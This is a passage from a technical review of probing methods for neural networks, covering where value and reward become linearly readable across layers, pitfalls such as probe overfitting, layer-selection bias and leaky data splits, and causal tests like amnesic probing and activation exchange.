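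The measurements cover only the final representation, so they don't show where value is easiest to read in either network. If the value head is linear, we expect the critic's curve to be high at the end, while the actor's could fall in late layers, as in the first row of the two-sign table. The earlier results for the Pong agent with separate networks give this some support.

### Pooling and memory

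Pooling can remove all the information about a target in a single step. Suppose a channel with 8 by 8 positions is 1 where the ball is and 0 everywhere else. A linear probe can read the ball's column with an R² of 1 by multiplying the value at each position by its column number and adding up the results. Averaging over the grid gives 1/64 regardless of where the ball is, so R² drops to 0. A linear probe can still detect perfectly whether a ball is present, because the average would be 0 without one. The peak for the ball's position therefore has to come before the pooling, however the network is trained.

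Shrinking the grid early also affects much later layers. The VGG networks in Harun and colleagues' comparison have five stages, and the standard version halves the grid's width and height in each. With 32 by 32 images, its last stage works on a 2 by 2 grid. The other version skips the first two halvings, so its last stage works on an 8 by 8 grid. Both versions have the same number of weights and were trained the same way. In the 11-layer pair trained with augmentation, skipping the early halvings raised the share of accuracy kept from 87% to 99%, leaving almost no fall after the peak. Larger images had a similar effect in these networks, possibly because they also give the late layers more positions to work with.

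A bottleneck may have the reverse effect if the network has another route for detail. The world model DIAMOND has such a route, and its probe performance peaks at the bottleneck, although overfitted probes may account for part of that peak.

Recurrence lets a layer hold information that is missing from the current input. In *A computational approach to visual ecology with deep reinforcement learning*, Sokoloski, Majnik and Berens (2024) trained agents with PPO to find food in a simulated field. An agent's satiety falls steadily and rises when it eats good food, and its reward at every moment equals its satiety. The camera image doesn't show satiety, so an agent without memory can't work out its own reward.

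The researchers compared agents with and without a recurrent layer after the image-processing layers, and also tried feeding satiety directly into the second of three fully connected layers. In the agent with neither the recurrent layer nor the satiety input, the value estimate was unrelated to satiety and mostly followed the time until the next meal. In the recurrent agent, satiety helped predict the value estimate even without the direct input, presumably because the agent could keep track of what it had eaten.

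These designs largely determine where a probe for immediate reward could succeed. In the agent with neither addition, reward should be close to unreadable at every layer. In the recurrent agent, it should first become readable at the recurrent layer, since the earlier layers receive only the current image. In the agent with direct input, it should be readable from the second fully connected layer on. These are predictions from the wiring, since Sokoloski and colleagues didn't fit probes at each layer. Their recurrent agents also had wider layers by default (128 units instead of 32), but widening a layer can't add information that doesn't reach it.

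Recurrence also adds time as a second kind of depth, as it did in the Sokoban agent.

### Convolutional networks and vision transformers on the same images

Harun and colleagues trained convolutional networks and small vision transformers on the same images and labels. They then fitted a statistical model that used eight properties of each network and its training to predict the share of accuracy kept. The choice between the two architectures had the least influence of the eight.

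The individual results are less uniform than this ranking suggests. The table compares ResNet-18 with a 12-block vision transformer, both trained on ImageNet-100 without augmentation. Accuracies are percentages averaged over the eight unfamiliar datasets. For each dataset, the best-layer accuracy is calculated as the last-layer accuracy divided by the share kept.

| Network | Image size | Best layer | Last layer | Average share kept |
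|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 32 × 32 | 36 | 17 | 41 |
| Vision transformer | 32 × 32 | 34 | 32 | 95 |
| ResNet-18 | 224 × 224 | 48 | 40 | 81 |
| Vision transformer | 224 × 224 | 47 | 32 | 64 |

At both image sizes, the two networks' best layers were about equally accurate, but the networks differed in how much accuracy they lost in later layers. The transformer lost almost none with small images but more than ResNet-18 with large ones. Deeper versions of both networks showed the same reversal. A statistical model that uses a single slope for the effect of architecture can therefore estimate a small effect even if the effect is large at both sizes, because the opposite effects partly cancel.

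The number of positions may help to explain the reversal. The transformer cuts every image into patches of 8 by 8 pixels, so it has 16 tokens for a small image and 784 for a large one. ResNet-18 shrinks the image in its first layers, so its later layers have very few positions left when the image is small. If so, which type peaks later depends on how each design handles a given image size.

The two networks are closely but not perfectly matched. Both trained for 100 passes over the data with the same optimizer, but their learning rates and batch sizes differed, and the transformer had about half as many weights. Each row also comes from a single network, so some of the difference may be due to chance.

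None of these matched comparisons probed for value, so they can't show why value was easiest to read before the last layer in the ConvNeXt encoder on Habitat. To isolate the effect of architecture, researchers would have to train a convolutional and a transformer encoder with reward on the same task, and probe both for the same values on the same recorded observations.

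## Can the probe or the data create the peak?

Yes, a depth curve can change shape while the network stays the same, because each score also depends on the probe, the examples and how the researcher picks the best layer. Differences in layer width alone can produce a peak, even when all the layers represent the target equally well. The main safeguards are using held-out data, fitting baselines with the same procedure, and choosing the layer without using test scores.

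### Wide layers give a probe more noise to fit

Suppose a layer outputs 256 numbers of pure noise, and a researcher fits a least-squares probe to 1,000 examples without any penalty on its weights. Each feature lets the probe match a little more of the target by chance. With k noise features and n examples, the expected R² on the fitting data is

E[R²] = k / (n − 1) = 256 / 999 ≈ 0.26

The probe appears to explain a quarter of the variance, although the layer contains nothing about the target. On new data, the weights it fitted to noise only add errors. If features and target are normally distributed, the expected squared error is larger than that of the best possible linear probe by the factor

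c = (1 + 1/n)(n − 2) / (n − k − 2)

With 256 features, c is 1.35, so the held-out R² is about −0.35. The last column below applies c to a layer where the best possible linear probe would reach an R² of 0.60.

| Features | Noise, fitting data | Noise, held-out data | True R² of 0.60, held-out data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.06 | −0.07 | 0.57 |
| 256 | 0.26 | −0.35 | 0.46 |
| 512 | 0.51 | −1.06 | 0.18 |

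Held-out scores are necessary, but they don't remove the effect of width. If a network narrowed from 512 units to 64 and then widened again, this probe would show a clear peak at the narrow layer even if the target were equally readable at every layer. The effect nearly disappears with 10,000 examples, where the probe scores 0.60 with 64 features and 0.58 with 512.

Cutting every layer to the same number of features doesn't solve the problem. If activations vary equally in all directions, a random projection from D dimensions to d keeps on average only d/D of the variance in a linearly readable target, so wide layers lose the most. Real activations usually vary mainly in a few directions, which reduces the loss but makes it differ from layer to layer. It is usually better to keep all features and tune a penalty separately for each layer.

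The best type of probe also depends on the number of examples. *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (2026) compared a probe restricted to three dimensions with a logistic regression on all dimensions. The restricted probe did better with 200 examples or fewer, and the logistic regression did better with 500 or more.

### Scaling, PCA and pooling

The handicap that a weight penalty puts on features with small values, described earlier for language models, can be large. Suppose one feature is an exact copy of the target, multiplied by a constant so that its variance is s², while the target's variance is 1. If the probe minimises the average squared error plus λw², where w is the feature's weight, then

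R² = 1 − (λ / (s² + λ))²

With λ = 0.1, R² is 0.99 for a feature with variance 1 and 0.17 for one with variance 0.01, although both contain the target exactly. Rescaling features to unit variance, using the fitting data only, removes this difference.

In transformers, a sudden change at the end of the curve may come from the final normalization. Yen (2026), in *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict*, found that the software library he used returns the last layer's activations after this normalization, but returns those of earlier layers without it. The average length of the activations fell from 393 at layer 27 to 273 at layer 28.

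PCA keeps the directions in which activations vary most, whether or not they are related to the target. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) used it to reduce 10,752 features to 128, which kept 52.7% of the variance at layer 22. The rest may have been mostly noise, or it may have included information about the target. The same number of components can also keep very different shares of the variance at different layers. Repeating the analysis with different numbers of components shows whether the peak depends on how many are kept.

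Averaging over positions can also hide a target, as with the ball's column in the previous section. Jeon, Cho and Suh (2026), in *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models*, checked this in networks for EEG, recordings of the brain's electrical activity. They replaced the average at the output layer with a trainable weighted one for two models on three datasets, which lowered the score in all six cases, by 0.007 to 0.069. Replacing the linear probe with a small nonlinear one improved the output layer's score by more than three points in at most one of 18 cases. So neither averaging nor the linear probe caused the low scores at the output of these networks.

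In other networks, a nonlinear probe does change the curve. It usually reduces the differences between layers, because it can do some of the rearranging that other layers do. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) probed ELMo, an early language model with two recurrent layers, for the grammatical links between words. A bilinear probe, which multiplies the activations of two words, scored 89.7% on layer 1 and 84.5% on layer 2. A probe with a hidden layer scored 92.5% and 89.5%, so the gap shrank from 5.2 points to 3.0.

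### Baselines and what they rule out

A depth curve is easier to interpret next to the scores of other inputs or targets that went through the same procedure.

| Baseline | What the researcher does | What a clearly higher real score rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Raw input | Fits the probe to the network's input | The target was equally readable before the first layer |
| Simple features | Fits a probe to a few known quantities, such as text length or elapsed time | Those quantities alone explain the score |
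| Untrained network | Gives the same architecture random weights | The architecture alone makes the target readable |
| Random projection | Mixes the input with random weights | Any mixture of the input would do as well |
| Random targets | Shuffles the targets among the examples | The probe fits noise equally well |
| Control task | Gives each word, or other recurring item, a random label | The probe gets its score by memorising items |

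Untrained networks can also have peaks. Jeon and colleagues built an EEG network in which a probe for imagined movements scored an AUC of 0.708 at an early stage but 0.507 at the output. An untrained copy had a similar curve, so they attributed the peak to the architecture of the early stages. One untrained copy is not enough for a precise comparison, because two random versions of the same network differed by 0.030 on average and by up to 0.115. A probe can also score higher on untrained layers than on the raw input, as happened with handwritten digits.

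Simple features explained most of a peak in Kazei (2026), *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*. In a 28-layer Qwen model, probes that predicted whether an upcoming answer would be correct did best in the middle layers. But the best probe was only 2.4 percentage points more accurate than the best prediction from features such as the question's words, topic and expected difficulty. Probes that distinguished refusals from wrong answers did best at the last layer, where they beat the same kind of baseline by 7.4 points. So the late peak is better evidence that the network contributes something beyond the question.

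Random targets are useful for regression as well. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) shuffled the targets ten times, averaged the resulting errors and defined

probe error reduction = 1 − (error on the real target) / (error on shuffled targets)

When computed with squared errors, this measure corrects for the effect of width in the first table. Overfitting multiplies both errors by the same factor c, which cancels, so the result is about 0.60 at every width. The cancellation is exact only for expected errors and probes without a penalty, but the measure is a useful check when layers differ greatly in size.

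Yen compared probes with random directions, a stricter baseline that involves no fitting. He trained the probes on cases where a text contradicts what a language model learned in training, and tested them on similar conflicts in another task. The probes' AUC reached 0.91 at layer 19 and 0.98 at layer 28. But 95% of random directions at layer 28 scored between 0.09 and 0.91, and the range was wide at every layer. After he corrected for testing 21 layers, only layer 28 beat the random directions, and only for two of three ways of drawing them. The high score at layer 19 is therefore weak evidence. The test sets were small (108 examples against 62 in the comparison above), and their structure let many arbitrary directions separate the examples.

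### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang asked whether a probe reads a property from the activations or learns the task itself. They mainly probed for each word's part of speech, such as noun or verb. They compared this with a control task, in which every word in the vocabulary gets one of 45 tags at random and keeps it in every sentence. A probe can do well on the control task only by recognizing the word and memorizing its tag. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. Lovering and colleagues later used this measure for Hex.

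On ELMo's first layer, a linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, so its selectivity, the difference between the two, was 26.0. A probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of only 4.5. Its slight advantage over the linear probe on the real task could easily come from memorising. Reducing the hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 and lowered accuracy by only 0.1 points.

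Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. For part of speech, the linear probe was more accurate on layer 1 (97.2% against 96.6%) but more selective on layer 2 (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that layer 1 gives the probe easier access to each word's identity, which helps it guess the part of speech. For grammatical links, the two measures favored the same layer, with the bilinear probe more accurate and slightly more selective on layer 1.

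Control accuracy depends on the layer as well as the probe, since the same linear probe scored 71.2% on the control task at layer 1 but about 65% at layer 2. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) makes a similar objection to judging a probe by its control accuracy. Its method, which probes a model through prompts, scored 74.48% on a control task and would therefore count as unselective, although other tests in the paper suggested that the method itself learns little. Activations usually identify the word, so they may contain the information needed to predict even random tags.

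### Description-length probing

A probe can reach the same final accuracy on two layers but need far more examples to do so on one of them. Minimum description length probing, which Voita and Titov (2020) introduced in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, includes this effort in the score. It measures how many bits a sender needs to transmit all the labels to a receiver who already has the activations.

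In the online version, the sender transmits the first t₁ labels without a model, at a cost of log₂ K bits each for K classes. Sender and receiver then fit the same probe to the labels sent so far, use its predictions to encode the next block, and repeat. The total is

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(block i + 1)

Here pᵢ is the probability that the probe fitted to the first tᵢ labels gives to all the correct labels in the next block. A variational version instead adds the cost of describing the probe's weights to the cost of the labels:

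L = KL(β ‖ α) − E[Σ log₂ p(y | z)]

where β is a distribution over the weights learned from the data, α is a fixed prior distribution, KL measures how far β is from α, and E averages over weights drawn from β.

Suppose there are 1,000 yes-or-no labels in blocks of 100, 100 and 800. For layer A, the probe gives the correct label a probability of 0.9 in the second block and 0.95 in the third. For layer B, the figures are 0.6 and 0.95. Encoding the first block takes 100 bits for both layers, and the third takes 59. The second takes 15 bits for A and 74 for B, so A has the shorter total description length, 174 bits compared with 233, even though the probes end up equally good.

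Voita and Titov repeated the part-of-speech experiment with a larger probe. At ELMo's input layer, accuracy was higher for the random tags (96.3%) than for the real ones (93.7%), but the random tags had a description length of 302 kilobits, compared with 173 for the real ones. Whether layer 1 or layer 2 had higher accuracy depended on the probe's random starting point, but their description lengths stayed well apart.

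The table compares the three measures for parts of speech. Accuracy and selectivity are from Hewitt and Liang's linear probe, and the online description length is from Voita and Titov's larger probe.

| Measure | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Better layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 97.2% | 96.6% | 1 |
| Selectivity | 26.0 | 31.4 | 2 |
| Description length | 96 kilobits | 115 kilobits | 1 |

Description length is the more direct measure of where a target is easiest to read, because it shows where a probe can learn the target most easily. Selectivity instead shows where the probe's accuracy depends least on memorising words.

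Its advantage in stability has limits. In a second set of seven language tasks, layer 1 always scored best under the variational code, but layer 2 scored slightly better under the online code for two tasks. Both codes are also written for labels. To apply them to value, one could replace −log₂ p with a squared error, using the bell-curve predictor from the first section. The online score would then be roughly the total squared error a probe makes as it learns from growing amounts of data.

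### When a reward probe detects time or score

Value often follows from quantities that are much easier to detect. If an agent earns 1 per step until the episode ends in n steps, its value is

V = (1 − γⁿ) / (1 − γ)

If the agent receives a reward of 1 at every step and γ = 0.99, the value is about 63 with 100 steps left and about 10 with 10 steps left, regardless of what else is happening. A probe can then predict value very well from a layer that represents an on-screen clock. The score or the agent's position in a level can have the same effect.

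One remedy is to measure what a layer adds to these quantities. Let R²(c) be the score of a probe that receives only time, score and position, and R²(c, z) the score of one that also receives the layer's activation. The share of the remaining variance that the layer explains is

(R²(c, z) − R²(c)) / (1 − R²(c))

Suppose time alone gives an R² of 0.70. Layer 3 scores 0.75 alone and 0.76 with time, while layer 8 scores 0.72 alone and 0.85 with time. The ordinary curve is higher at layer 3, but layer 8 explains 50% of the variance left over after time, compared with 20% for layer 3. The adjusted curve measures something narrower, though, because time left can be a real part of value and the adjustment removes it.

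Research on language models suggests another approach. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether copying an activation from a chain of reasoning will help the model recover the right answer. Copying helps more often when the activation comes from early in the chain. One control therefore gives all activations at the same position a single random label, so a probe can succeed only by detecting position. Another shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position, which preserves only the effect of position. Probes trained on the real labels outperformed this second control by an average of 0.28 and 0.26 AUC in the two models tested. To apply the second control to value probes, a researcher could shuffle the value targets among states with the same number of steps left.

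### Neighbouring frames, rare rewards and the agent's own policy

Successive frames of a game look almost the same and have almost the same value. If a random split puts one frame in the fitting data and the next in the test data, a probe can score well by recognizing the episode. This probably raises scores most in layers that preserve a lot of visual detail, which could move the peak towards the input.

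Splitting closely related examples between fitting and test data can greatly change a probe's accuracy. Yen's examples came in nearly identical pairs with opposite labels. At layer 8, accuracy was 0.244, far below chance, when the pairs were split, and 0.56 when they were kept together. Neighbouring frames have similar targets, so splitting them should raise scores instead.

The solution is to keep each episode entirely on one side of the split, as Bush and colleagues did with their Sokoban agent. Shuffling the targets of individual frames won't reveal this leak, because it destroys the similarity between neighbouring frames' targets. A better test is to assign each episode a random number and use it as the target for every frame in that episode. If a probe can predict that number on held-out frames, the split leaks.

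A large test set may contain little independent data, because frames from the same episode are correlated. With episodes of 1,000 frames, 20,000 test frames come from only 20 episodes, and standard errors that treat all frames as independent will be much too small.

Accuracy is misleading when rewards are rare. If a reward occurs in 2% of frames, a probe that always predicts "no reward" is 98% accurate at every layer. Its F1 score for rewards is 0, and a probe that always predicts a reward scores only 0.04. *Light-weight probing of unsupervised representations for Reinforcement Learning* and *On the Importance of Feature Decorrelation for Unsupervised Representation Learning* both report F1 for this kind of target. But 20,000 test frames would contain only 400 rewards. If a probe detects 60% of them, that figure has a standard error of at least 2.4 percentage points, so small differences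 between layers are hard to interpret.

Scores also depend on whose games supply the states, as in the comparison of shared and separate actors and critics. The two Atari papers took their reward frames from the same public recordings, but the first used frames from early in the recorded agent's training and the second used the last 100,000, when it played best. Rewards and typical situations probably differ between these samples, so the scores aren't comparable across the papers. The choice of games can also change which layer scores highest. A strong agent rarely makes serious mistakes, so value in its games may vary mainly with time left, whereas value in a weak agent's games may vary more with threats and errors. Time left could be readable at a different depth from threats and errors.

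### The best of many layers looks better than it is

Suppose 24 layers all have a true R² of 0.60, and each measured score has an independent standard error of 0.01. The largest of 24 independent normal errors averages about 1.95 standard errors, so the best observed score averages

0.60 + 1.95 × 0.01 ≈ 0.62

The curve has a highest point even though no layer is better than the others. In practice, errors are correlated, because all layers share the same test examples and neighbouring layers contain much of the same information. If every pair of layers has an error correlation of ρ, the bias in the best score is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). With ρ = 0.9, the best score averages about 0.606.

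Correlation between the layers' errors also makes the layers easier to compare. The standard error of the difference between two layers is 0.01 × √(2(1 − ρ)), which is 0.014 for independent errors and 0.0045 for ρ = 0.9. A difference of 0.02 could therefore easily be noise if the errors are independent, but it is convincing if ρ = 0.9, provided the researcher chose the two layers beforehand.

Jeon and colleagues measured the bias on real data by choosing the layer on separate validation data instead of the test data. This lowered the peak by 0.034 on average and by as much as 0.191. In 9 of 36 cases, an intermediate layer had seemed better than the output only because they had chosen it on test data. In one of these, the intermediate layer went from 0.006 better than the output to 0.139 worse. A clear intermediate peak remained in 11 cases.

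Other studies found much smaller effects. The bias was at most 0.010 in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*. In *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (2026), the curves were so smooth that the top three layers differed by less than 0.015 in every model tested, and choosing among them hardly mattered. One of the EEG datasets had only 159 test examples from four people, which helps explain its larger errors. Lovering and colleagues reported selectivity for their Hex patterns at the layer with the highest test accuracy. With about 500 test boards per pattern, choosing the layer this way should have added at most two percentage points. That matters more for the position of the peak than for whether the agent represents the pattern.

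A permutation test can include the selection step. The researcher shuffles the targets, refits the probes at every layer, records the best score, and repeats this many times. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) uses the formula

p = (1 + number of shuffled runs at least as good as the real one) / (1 + number of shuffled runs)

*Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Brzezinka, 2026) applied such a test to language models that read 42 famous and 42 invented names. With shuffled labels, the best layer's AUC exceeded a threshold of about 0.70 to 0.74 in 5% of runs. For a single layer fixed in advance, the threshold would be roughly 0.6. Probes trained on the real labels reached 0.99 to 1.00, so picking the best layer can't explain those scores. The test shows that some layer contains the information, but not that the best layer is better than its neighbours.

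### Correlated errors can look like a gradual rise

Correlation between layers reduces the bias in the peak's height, but it can also produce a smooth hump that looks like a real pattern. *One Mistake, Three Layers* (Rahimimovassagh, Brown and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem for the related question of the depth at which a target first becomes readable. A common rule for finding that depth requires the score to exceed a noise threshold at three layers in a row.

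In a test on artificial data with 65 stages and a weak signal starting at stage 20, the three-stage rule found the signal two stages late when the noise was independent. When the noise in neighbouring stages had a correlation of 0.9, the rule reported the signal at stage 1, 19 stages too early. Requiring five stages in a row gave the correct answer. On shuffled targets from a real protein-structure network, the three-stage rule found a signal in 12% to 17% of runs and the five-stage rule in 4% to 7%, compared with an intended 5%. The right number of stages depends on the correlation, so researchers should check it for each network. They must apply the same shuffle at every layer to preserve that correlation.

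In the real network, the target was readable from the first block, so the depth at which it first became readable was uninformative. Rahimimovassagh and colleagues therefore also reported the first layer to reach 90% of the gain from the first layer's score to the best score. If the first layer scores 0.20 and the best one 0.70, this is the first layer at or above 0.20 + 0.9 × 0.50 = 0.65. When scores plateau over many layers, this depth is usually more stable than the position of the highest score, although noise in the maximum still affects it.

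### Reporting a peak with uncertainty

For a reward-relevant target, the following procedure covers the main problems above.

1. Before looking at any scores, fix the target, the policy that generates the states, the layers to probe, the type of probe and the measure. Check that the network's weights have loaded completely. Rahimimovassagh and colleagues found a public protein model with 128 missing parameters, which the software would have replaced with random values without any obvious sign of trouble.
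2. Divide whole episodes into fitting, validation and test sets.
3. Rescale the features with the fitting data, and tune the penalty separately for each layer on the validation data.
4. Run the same procedure on the raw input, on several untrained copies of the network, on simple features such as time and score, and on shuffled targets. Plot these curves beside the real one.
5. Choose the best layer on the validation episodes, and use the test episodes only for the final scores.
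6. Resample the test episodes with replacement, say 1,000 times, using the same episodes for every layer. Each time, record the difference between the chosen layer and every other layer. These paired differences are more informative than separate error bars, because errors that all layers share cancel out.
7. Repeat the analysis with probes refitted to resampled fitting episodes. As *Excess Separability* (2026) points out, a bootstrap that keeps the probe fixed misses the variation from fitting it.
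8. Report the full curve, the chosen layer's test score and every layer that the data can't distinguish from it, with a correction for the number of comparisons. Kazei reports a similar range, all layers within one standard deviation of the best, and for one target it covers nearly the whole network. In such a case the data show only a plateau.

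## Does a peak show that a layer computes or uses the information?

A peak shows only where a probe can read a quantity most easily. That layer may not have computed the quantity, later layers may not use it, and the network's behaviour may not depend on it. In several networks, changing the activations at the most readable layer had almost no effect on the output, while changing those at a less readable layer had a large effect. But altering some directions found by probes does change behaviour, so a probe can still be a good starting point for finding information the network uses.

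### Four claims behind one curve

The two-sign agent from the section on architecture shows why these claims are separate. Its best action depends only on x₁, while its value depends on the product x₁x₂. Two versions of the agent have identical depth curves for the product, with an R² of 0 at the input and 1 at both layers.

| Claim | Residual second layer, policy head only | Plain second layer, policy and value heads |
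|---|---|---|
| A linear probe can read the product at layer 2 | Yes | Yes |
| Layer 2 made it readable | No, layer 1 did | No, layer 1 did |
| Later parts of the network use it | No | Yes, the value head does |
| The agent's actions depend on it | No | No |

Even when an agent has a value head, its actions may not depend on the value estimate. Many agents, including those trained with PPO, use the estimate only during training and choose actions from the policy head's output. AlphaZero's moves do depend on its value estimate, because its tree search uses the estimate to compare positions.

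### What rises, peaks, plateaus and falls can mean

A transformer's residual stream after block L is a sum:

zᴸ = z⁰ + g¹ + g² + … + gᴸ

Here z⁰ is the input's vector and gˡ is the increment that block l adds. A probe on zᴸ takes only the total as input. A researcher can test whether block L added information about the target by subtracting the residual stream before the block from the stream after it and fitting a probe to the difference. This test can produce both false positives and false negatives.

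Suppose the target t is a random sign, and one entry of the stream holds t + x₁x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are two other random signs stored in separate entries. A linear probe can't compute the product and subtract it, so its R² for t is 0.5. A block then adds −x₁x₂ to the entry, leaving t alone and raising R² to 1. The block caused the whole rise by removing interference, but a probe on the increment (what the block added) misses this and scores 0, because the increment contains no information about t. The opposite error occurs if a block adds a second copy of something the stream already holds. A probe on the increment then scores 1, although the block made nothing newly readable.

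A peak can also be the sum of many weak contributions. Suppose each block adds t plus independent noise, with nine times the variance of t, along the same direction. After k blocks the stream holds kt plus k pieces of noise, and

R² = k² / (k² + 9k) = k / (k + 9)

A probe on one block's increment alone scores 0.10, but a probe on the stream scores 0.53 after ten blocks and 0.69 after twenty. If later blocks add only noise, the curve peaks at block 20, even though that block contributed no more than any of the nineteen before it.

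A plateau often means that residual connections are carrying the quantity forward. To check, a researcher can apply the probe fitted at one layer to the next layer without refitting it. If it still works, the quantity probably lies along the same direction. If it fails but a newly fitted probe works, the encoding has probably changed. However, a change of scale alone can make the old probe fail. If the next layer doubles the relevant entry, the old probe predicts 2y for a target y with mean 0, and R² drops from 1 to 0. Refitting only a slope and a constant on the old probe's output avoids this.

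Even a probe that transfers perfectly doesn't prove copying, because a block can erase a quantity and write it again in the same place. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, found that BERT can restore information removed from an earlier layer. They edited one layer so that linear probes could no longer read parts of speech there, then probed the layers after it. Accuracy in those later layers was only 6 to 13 percentage points below normal when the edited layer was one of the first seven, but 17 to 46 points below when it was in the second part of the network. The later layers may have rebuilt the information from nonlinear traces that the edit missed.

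When a linear probe's accuracy falls after a peak, the later layers may have lost the information or changed it to a nonlinear form, as the first section explained. If a nonlinear probe recovers the target, the information is still there, but a nonlinear probe that fails may need more data. Accuracy can also fall after the network has used the information. An agent that compares two action values needs to keep only which action was better, so its later layers can drop both values.

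### Readable properties that the task doesn't need

In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. They trained one set of networks only on sentence pairs in the past tense, so tense couldn't help with the task. They then probed the networks' sentence vectors for tense, using new sentences in the past and present tenses.

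In a recurrent network that averages over the words, the probe reached 82.8%, compared with 82.9% for a network trained on the same amount of ordinary data. Guessing gives 50%. The results for singular and plural subjects and objects were similar.

Much of this readability came from word vectors pretrained on a different task. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random word vectors and used the full training data, accuracy for tense fell from 82.5% to 61.4%. But tense was still about equally readable whether or not it could help with the model's task. Many features could likewise stay readable in an agent with a pretrained encoder even if its policy ignores them.

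The past-tense data may have contained some mistakes, since the automatic sorting agreed with the original tense labels only 89% of the time. The researchers avoided this problem with an artificial task, in which the network had to decide whether two strings began with the same letter, a or b. They inserted a c into a random half of the strings. The c was irrelevant to the answer, but a probe still detected it well above chance. Smaller networks kept less of this information. The probes in all these experiments were small nonlinear networks, so the results don't show that the properties were linearly readable.

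### Removing a property

Researchers test whether a network uses a quantity by changing its activations, usually in one of three ways.

| Intervention | What the researcher changes | Main risks |
|---|---|---|
| Removal | Deletes the directions from which a probe reads the quantity | Other information goes too, or other layers compensate |
| Exchange | Copies part of an activation from a run on another input | The mixture may never occur naturally, or the inputs may differ in other ways |
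| Steering | Adds a multiple of a chosen direction | The activation leaves its normal range, or later layers cancel the change |

Removing one direction takes a single step. If w is a probe's weight vector, scaled to length 1, the edited activation is

h′ = h − (wᵀh)w

A probe along w then gives the same output for every input. Other directions may carry the same property, so Elazar and colleagues fitted a new classifier and repeated the step until no classifier clearly beat guessing the most common answer. They applied this to BERT's last layer and measured how well the model still predicted words. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

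Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated three of the six experiments with more precise methods. Mean projection removes one direction per class, the difference between that class's average activation and the average of the other classes. The table gives word-prediction accuracy in per cent. BERT could see the words it was predicting, so its accuracy was 94% before any removal.

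| Property | Probe accuracy | Original removal | Random control | Mean projection | Random control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical links | 76.0 | 7.1 | 12.3 | 79.5 | 94.0 |
| Fine parts of speech | 89.5 | 12.3 | 56.5 | 65.4 | 93.9 |
| Coarse parts of speech | 92.3 | 61.9 | 89.7 | 86.9 | 94.1 |
| Named entities | 93.5 | 83.1 | 92.6 | – | – |
| Phrase starts | 85.1 | 94.2 | 93.8 | – | – |
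| Phrase ends | 83.1 | 94.3 | 93.9 | – | – |

Probes could read phrase starts and ends fairly well, but removing that information did not hurt the model's performance. Elazar and colleagues also found almost no correlation (0.085, p = 0.87) between probe accuracy and the effect of removal across the properties they tested. With only six properties, a fairly strong correlation could easily go undetected, so the phrase-boundary result is the better evidence.

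The large drops for other properties are less reliable. Removing grammatical links took 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions, leaving only 30 for any task. When Dobrzeniecka and colleagues reran the original method, random removal did more damage than targeted removal for both grammatical links and fine-grained parts of speech. With mean projection, the loss for grammatical links shrank from 87 points to 15, and random removal did almost nothing. The model does use these properties, but much less than the first results suggested. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues couldn't retest phrase boundaries because the data were unavailable. Removing those boundaries with the original method had no effect, so removing them with mean projection, which is more precise, probably wouldn't either.

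Elazar and colleagues also removed coarse part-of-speech information from each layer in turn. When the words were visible, probes could read this information at every layer with more than 80% accuracy, but removing it did the most harm at layer 11 of 12, where the model's accuracy fell by 41 points. When the words were hidden, the information was easiest to read in the last layers, but removing it did the most harm around layer 3 and at layer 12. The number of dimensions removed varied between layers, so the exact ranking of layers by harm is uncertain.

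*How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) proposes a way to score such edits. Completeness C measures how fully an edit changes the target property, and selectivity S measures how well it leaves other properties alone. Reliability combines them:

R = 2CS / (C + S)

An edit that does nothing has perfect selectivity but no completeness, so its reliability is 0. It is still unclear how selective the value-neuron ablations described earlier are.

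### When other layers compensate

Even if removing a quantity has no effect, the network may still use it. Suppose two layers both signal a threat, and an agent retreats if either signal is present. Removing only one signal doesn't change the agent's action, but removing both does.

Language models show something similar. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found that when they disabled one attention layer, another compensated. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) traced part of this effect to neurons in the last feedforward layer. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) offers a different explanation for one grammatical task: some attention heads already counteract others in the unedited model, so removing one group also weakens the other's opposing effect. Under either explanation, the output changes by less than the removed part normally contributes.

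### Exchanging activations between inputs

An exchange, the method Jenner and colleagues used on Leela's squares, takes four steps:

1. Choose two inputs that differ in the target and in as little else as possible.
2. Run the network on both and save the activations.
3. Run the second input again, but replace part of one layer's activation with the saved values from the first.
4. Check whether the output moves towards the output for the first input.

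In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) studied a 12-block vision transformer that counts black shapes. One image contained shapes A and B, and the other only A. They copied the activation at A's position from the two-shape run into the one-shape run. In the middle layers, this changed the answer from 1 to 2, although A was the same in both images. The copied activation must have held some information about the total, but linear probes on activations at shape positions predicted the count poorly in those layers.

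In the last layers, probes on the object patches were more than 90% accurate, but exchanging the patches had no effect. The model classifies from the class token, so it doesn't use the patches after the last block. Probes on the class token passed 90% accuracy in the middle layers, but exchanging the token changed the answer only in the final ones. Huang and Chang suggest that the middle layers are still writing new information into the token, which would overwrite an early exchange. They tested 20 image pairs on one network. In the examples with three or four shapes, copying the patches often failed to restore the full count.

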